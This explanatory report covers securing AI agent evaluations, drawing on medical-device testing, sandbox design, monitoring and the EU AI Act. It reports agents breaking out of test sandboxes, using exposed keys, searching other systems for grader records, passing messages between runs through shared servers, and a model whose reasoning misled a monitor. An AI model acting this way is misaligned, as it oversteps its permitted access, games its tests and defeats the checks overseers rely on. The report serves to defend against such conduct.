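A developer submits a finished algorithm for a specific task and group of patients. The centre runs it on the hidden images in a secure, isolated environment and sends the developer a report on how well it did, without sharing the images. In an example from MIDRC, the result is an AUC of 0.82. The developer can use the report in an application to the FDA.

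The developer can still learn something about the hidden images by submitting one version after another. This problem is worse for AI devices because manufacturers update them often and new images with reliable diagnoses are expensive. *The reusable holdout* addresses a similar problem, but its guarantees require far more records than most medical test sets contain. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), co-written by FDA scientists, looks for methods that work with smaller samples.

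The paper treats each new version as a claim that the change is acceptable, and limits the chance of ever approving a bad version. If a developer submits 20 bad versions and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The evaluator wants to keep that overall chance at 5%, even though the developer chooses each version after seeing earlier results.

If the evaluator reports only whether a version passed, ten rounds can branch into 1,023 possible tests. Dividing the 5% allowance equally among them would leave about 0.005% for each, and real improvements would rarely pass. The paper uses procedures that can carry the unused allowance forward when a version succeeds, which makes later improvements easier to approve. These methods also work when the evaluator can't see inside the model. But the paper assumes developers won't deliberately use earlier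 results to overfit to the test.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

Evaluators of AI agents could adopt much of this. Traceability would have helped in Irregular's tests, where the models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. In a validation file for medical software, that statement would need a link to a test showing it was true. A reviewer could have noticed the missing test without understanding anything about the models' motives.

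Evaluators could also borrow from the safety classes, which start from the worst possible harm and give credit for protections outside the software. For example, they could rate a hacking test by what the model could do if it reached the internet. A firewall would count as an outside protection, but an instruction in the prompt would not, since it works only if the model follows it.

An independent party can also hold the test data for AI evaluations, though this is harder to arrange. MIDRC can run a developer's algorithm on its own computers, but the developer of a leading AI model may not want to hand over its most valuable asset, so evaluators often send their questions to the developer instead. To keep the questions from the developer, both sides would have to trust a secure system that neither fully controls.

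### A product that looks for a way out

Medical testing assumes that the product will not try to get out of its test. A program that reads kidney scans may be badly wrong, but it doesn't search the hospital's network for the correct diagnoses. MIDRC can therefore concentrate on keeping developers away from its hidden images. AI agents have already violated this assumption. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents themselves searched another company's systems for records of the grader.

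This also changes how to interpret a failure rate. A scan reader that fails on one patient in a thousand will usually keep failing on similar patients at about that rate. An agent that finds a rare weakness can keep using it, or share it, as OpenAI's agents did. An evaluator therefore can't treat a small hole in a sandbox like a rare coding error. Someone has to test the sandbox by attacking it before a capable model goes into it.

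Silent running works for a scan reader because its only output is a prediction, which the hospital can withhold. The company can also withhold the text that TORTUS drafts. But an agent chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. If the evaluator blocks an email or a booking, the agent needs a simulated reply to continue, and from then on the test is only as realistic as that simulation. The agent may also detect that it is being tested, whereas the kidney model could not detect whether doctors saw its predictions.

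The order of the stages in medical testing can also be a misleading guide for AI evaluations. Medical developers expose more patients to a product as they gather evidence that it is safe, whereas evaluators of dangerous abilities often test a model with its safeguards off before customers get the safer version. The people at risk from an AI evaluation may also have no connection with it. Patients can agree to take part in a clinical trial, but the companies that Irregular's test models attacked had not agreed to be part of the test.

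Medical regulators face a milder form of the problem. The MHRA says its existing rules largely assume a product that stays the same and behaves predictably, while language models can drift outside their intended purpose without anyone changing the product. In live care, the remedy is for a clinician to approve each note. Similarly, a person could approve each action by an agent that reaches the outside world. But a doctor reviews one note per consultation, while a hacking agent may take thousands of actions in a run. The reviewer would have to stay alert through all of them, with far less time for each.

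## Choosing safeguards: how much realism to allow in a test

Because a person can't approve every action an agent takes, evaluators have to decide in advance what it will be able to reach. Most tests use one of four set-ups, or a mixture of them:

| Set-up | What a test can measure | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Fully sealed, with no connection except to the model | Skill at tasks whose materials all fit in the sandbox | Whatever the agent reads, to the company hosting the model; details of the evaluator's systems, through transcripts |
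| Sealed, with copies of outside services | Work that involves installing software, sending email or making bookings | The same, plus messages between runs that share a copy |
| Limited access to approved sites | Work that needs current web pages or a real service | Whatever those sites let visitors send or store |
| Open internet with live monitoring | What an attacker with an ordinary connection could do, including deceiving people | Anything, until the monitor stops the run |

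### What sealing achieves

Even a sealed sandbox normally needs one connection, to the computers that run the model. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards to allow only this connection by default, and to keep its access keys outside the sandbox. If the developer hosts the model, the developer receives everything the agent reads.

An agent can also learn about the evaluator from inside a sealed sandbox. AISI had blocked all outside access except its own links to language models, but the OpenClaw agent still used names in network settings and security certificates to work out who was running it. Anyone who could read the transcript could then see these details.

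The Hugging Face incident is some of the best evidence for using more than one barrier. According to OpenAI, on July 9 an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but separate network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package server, which those controls allowed it to contact.

The package server was a copied service, and copies can be realistic enough for many tests. When OpenAI simulated the replies that real systems would send to its coding agent, a judge model could not tell the simulated replies from real ones. But if several runs can write to the same copy, the agents in those runs can use it to exchange messages. A copied website also can't show how the real site's users would react.

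### Why a list of approved sites can fail

OpenAI gave some of its training runs a cached web service, which let agents read internet content under central controls. On May 26, agents using this service found six Hugging Face access keys that their owners had exposed, and used them to write to the site. One agent then set up a small program on the site that could fetch pages from other sites. About an hour after requesting a file on Hugging Face, the agents were searching Google through this program. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July attack.

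Approving a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub can give an agent access to much more than that site, because users can store files there and sometimes run programs. Evaluators can let the agent download but not upload. Saving the necessary pages in advance is safer, because even a download request can carry information out in the requested address.

OpenAI now bars its high-risk runs from reaching the internet directly or through another service. These runs can use only a cached internet service, and only for specific tasks. Other research runs may fetch live pages on a case-by-case basis. Given what happened in May, the value of this rule depends on whether the cached service accepts anything from an agent other than read requests.

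In Hawk, the software METR uses to run evaluations, an evaluator can choose the isolation level and permitted sites for each task. Under strict isolation, the evaluator also has to separately allow web searches that the model's developer carries out, because these search tools run outside the sandbox and stay connected when the evaluator locks it.

AISI reports that it already used detailed network controls in all its evaluations except the hacking ranges. It has disclosed no similar incident from those other evaluations, but it was still auditing them when it reported this, and they may also have given agents less reason to go out of scope.

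### When open internet access is worth the risk

AISI's agents had internet access to download tools, but a well-stocked copy of a software library could meet much of that need. Live access is most useful when the result depends on how real people react, for example whether a project's maintainer would accept malicious code. But evaluators have no right to attack people who haven't agreed to take part, so volunteers could play the maintainers on a private copy of the project's hosting site.

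That leaves few good reasons to give a hacking agent access to the open internet. Access is easier to justify for harmless tasks that need live information, such as checking today's train times.

AISI now requires a justification for each decision to grant access. This requirement replaces a judgement it had made about less capable models, so a justification should lapse when a new model arrives. For tests of unreleased models that need the internet, Anthropic wants to work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

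### Repairing the test before it starts

**Separate logins and services.** In early July, OpenAI stopped giving new runs a shared login for the package server, but within days agents were leaving messages on the rebuilt server. Separate logins help investigators trace actions to particular runs, but they don't isolate runs that can write to the same server. OpenAI later planned to isolate, restrict or replace the services that runs depend on, and to put high-risk runs behind two independent network barriers. Evaluators who can't provide a separate package server for every run can have runs share one that none of them can write to.

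**Testing the sandbox.** Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its partners now have to verify that configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. This test should be closely supervised and run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model escapes, it should stop and report how it did so.

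This check could have found the kind of unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited. But if the model fails to escape, the evaluator learns only that those attempts failed. A few failures are weak evidence about a test with thousands of runs, so Anthropic suggests probing at length. Transcripts of successful escapes are also hazardous, and a developer who trained on them could teach a later model to escape.

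**Checking that tasks are solvable.** Agents at both OpenAI and AISI went furthest out of scope when they were stuck. Anthropic asks partners to confirm that each task can be solved in principle, while AISI is adding checks that the intended route works. AISI's check is more useful for a sealed test, because sealing the sandbox can make a solvable task unsolvable. The evaluator can run a known solution in the finished sandbox, and again whenever the network settings change.

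This is difficult at the frontier, because a test with only tasks people have solved can't measure abilities beyond theirs. Evaluators who keep unsolved tasks, like those in ExploitGym, can at least let the agent give up without penalty.

**True statements of scope.** Anthropic's partners must state the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt. They should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong, as it was in Irregular's tests, while a claim becomes false. The model might not follow the instruction for a whole run, though, since a reminder had much less effect on Mythos 5 after only three more steps.

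### What monitoring can catch

A live monitor needs the same statement of scope, because an attack on the permitted target looks much like an attack on any other target. Anthropic wants partners to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and to end any run that goes out of scope.

Anthropic also tested several monitors on its own incidents and found that its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three of the incidents Anthropic studied in depth, but they would also block much of the hacking that a hacking test needs to measure. A filter from Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two of the three. A new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning misled it.

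OpenAI's coding product has a similar reviewer, a second model that checks actions requiring extra permission. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried. These results are encouraging, but the companies already knew what had gone wrong when they chose the tests, so monitors could do worse on new kinds of misconduct.

Speed matters as well as accuracy. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something concerning. The alerted teams are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the approach of June 27, when responders let the run continue. Pausing within an hour would have been soon enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which took days.

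It would have been too slow for the malicious PyPI package, which 15 systems installed in about an hour. Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspicious action before the harness carries it out, then ends the task and alerts a person. Evaluators need this kind of monitor wherever a single action can do irreversible harm. Anthropic uses a modified version during training so that the model isn't rewarded for learning to evade it.

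### Who may read hazardous questions and answers

Network controls don't protect a red-team dataset from the people who can open it. Its owner can divide access into tiers, for example:

| Reader | Questions | Answers | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | A few harmless examples | None | Scores and summaries |
| Approved researchers | All but the most sensitive | None; the owner scores their results | None |
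| Staff running the test | Those in their test | None; a separate grader holds them | Their own runs |
| Outside auditors | All | All, on the owner's computers | All, on the owner's computers |

Transcripts need as much protection as answers, because the transcript of a successful run contains correct answers or a working attack. The owner can still release some transcripts after review. Anthropic published the full transcript of the PyPI incident so that others could build on its analysis.

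Approving people doesn't guarantee that they will use their access as intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key, then used models for work nobody had assigned them. One of the models was Mythos Preview, running without the filters that block dangerous biology. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider told Anthropic about it in April 2026 and Anthropic closed it the same day. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic had not considered the platforms these contractors used as a source of risk.

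An agent can also apply for access, as OpenAI's agents did on May 26 when they requested two restricted benchmark datasets on Hugging Face. Dataset owners should confirm an applicant's identity through the applicant's institution, since an agent can fill in a form with someone else's account.

Restricting access makes errors harder to find, because outsiders must rely on auditors the owner chose. The owner can reduce this problem by letting auditors freely publish their error counts and overall judgement, and by removing only hazardous details from their reports.

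Access to models raises the same difficulty. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. This reportedly caused concern within the institute and the British government. Whatever the reason, a developer that can refuse a test also controls what outsiders can learn about a model before its release.

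### The hospital's choices at each stage

The hospital in the earlier example wants to know how often its agent would send a patient's details to the wrong person. It first has to decide where the model runs. If the developer hosts the model, even a sealed test on real records sends those records to another company. The hospital could test with invented patients' records until it has either a model on its own computers or a lawful agreement with the developer.

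AISI's sandboxing protocol treats tools, protection of the host computer and network access as separate choices. This agent needs few tools and has no reason to run code, so the hospital can restrict those tightly and concentrate on data and the network. It could proceed like this:

| Stage | Data | Network access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tests | A dozen invented patients | None | Fresh sandbox for each run |
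| Realistic tests | Invented patients who would trigger known past mistakes | Copies of the mail and booking systems | Separate copies for each run; answer key stored elsewhere |
| Simulated use | Invented patients, some played by actors | The same copies | Clinicians review every letter |
| Silent trial | Current patients' records, which the agent can read but not change | Hospital records only; simulated replies from mail and bookings | Few people can open transcripts; the hospital deletes them on a fixed date |
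| Supervised live use | Current patients' records | The booking system and family doctors' addresses | Staff approve every letter and booking; each login opens only the records for one task |

Invented patients are better than synthetic ones in the second stage because the hospital knows which mistakes it is looking for. Synthetic records could help find mistakes nobody has thought of, but the hospital would then have to reuse one fixed set and protect both the records and the transcripts.

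The list of approved addresses in the last stage prevents the agent from writing to a stranger, but a letter about one patient can still go to another patient's doctor, which is the mistake the hospital cares about most. Staff have to catch these letters, and they may check less carefully as the agent improves. The hospital could measure how many mistakes staff notice by inserting letters that contain deliberate ones, written about invented patients and addressed to a mailbox it controls.

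### Which assumption decides

Suppose the hospital is ready to move on from the copied systems and is considering a test that can reach approved sites. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The hospital plans 1,000 runs, and an out-of-scope action that reaches the outside world causes £20,000 of harm on average. The copied set-up lets through 1% of attempts, because someone may have configured it wrongly. Approved sites let through 10%, and open internet with monitoring lets through 20%.

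The expected harm is the number of runs × the chance that an agent attempts such an action in a run × the share of attempts that get through × £20,000. The table uses three values for the chance of an attempt. The lowest is the rate from Anthropic's first log search and the highest is the rate from AISI's hacking test, both borrowed only to show the range.

| Chance of an attempt in each run | Copied services | Approved sites | Open internet, monitored |
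|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 23,500 | £9 | £85 | £170 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £200 | £2,000 | £4,000 |
| 1 in 12 | £17,000 | £167,000 | £333,000 |

Suppose there is a 5% chance that using approved sites would reveal a fault the copies hide, and that this fault would cost £100,000 after launch. The more realistic test is worth £5,000 to the hospital. It is worth running if the risk is 1 in 1,000, which adds £1,800 of expected harm, but not if the risk is 1 in 12, which adds £150,000. The break-even risk is about 1 in 360.

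The result here depends mainly on the chance of an attempt, because the published rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. Doubling the value of the realistic test or halving the harm would move the break-even point by only a factor of two. The hospital therefore needs to measure the rate for its own agent and task. It can start in the copied set-up by adding false exits, such as an outside mailbox that appears to work, and counting how often agents use them. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research systems. About 1,080 runs without an attempt would give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 360, provided the runs are independent and the agent doesn't behave better because it recognises the false exits.

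The size of the harm can also decide the result if a rare action could be disastrous. If one action in a hundred exposed a whole database at a cost of £10 million, the average harm would rise to about £120,000 and the break-even point would fall to about 1 in 2,200. The hospital has much more control over this assumption, because a login that opens one patient's record at a time makes such a loss far less likely, however the agent behaves.

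Open internet access adds risk without any benefit in this case, because the agent doesn't need it for its task. A hacking test might benefit more from access, but strangers would bear the harm, so the evaluator can't simply weigh its own benefit against their losses.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover these tests?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, after the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. It can demand documents, evaluate models and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover. Just before that date, The Next Web reported that the responsible unit had 36 people.

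Whether the Act applies to a test is disputed. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development of systems and models not yet on the market or in service. As MLex (2026) explains, this exemption does not cover real-world testing, but it is unclear what happens when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test.

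Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks it's a stretch to say that an agent enters service when it escapes. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview, also quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On that reading, whether the Act applies depends on whether containment holds, which an evaluator can't know in advance.

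Lawyers also disagree about models that companies use only internally. The law firm Weil says the Act generally doesn't cover these models if they aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect individuals' rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that companies can't assume this. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings under which the Act would cover internal use, and examines the scientific research exception as an objection to them.

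Whether the research exception applies may differ between models in the same incident. It more plausibly covers the persistent model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release that model. GPT-5.6 Sol is a public model, and if it was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it ran its tests before release. If a company releases a model after testing it, the Commission could also argue that the company already had duties during the tests. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission counts a model's lifecycle, and the duties that go with it, from the main training run.

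OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026) adds in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

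The Commission was still assessing both companies' replies in early December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or found that either company had broken the law.

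The dispute also affects what the public and regulators learn about future incidents. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), and the Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but if the exemption covers tests even after an escape, another developer in the same position could choose not to report.

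A hospital in the EU could face a milder version of the same uncertainty. The Act doesn't give a general definition of real-world conditions, so it may be unclear whether a silent trial on current patients is exempt development or real-world testing. Either way, the hospital would have to protect its patients' records, because the exemption doesn't suspend other EU law.
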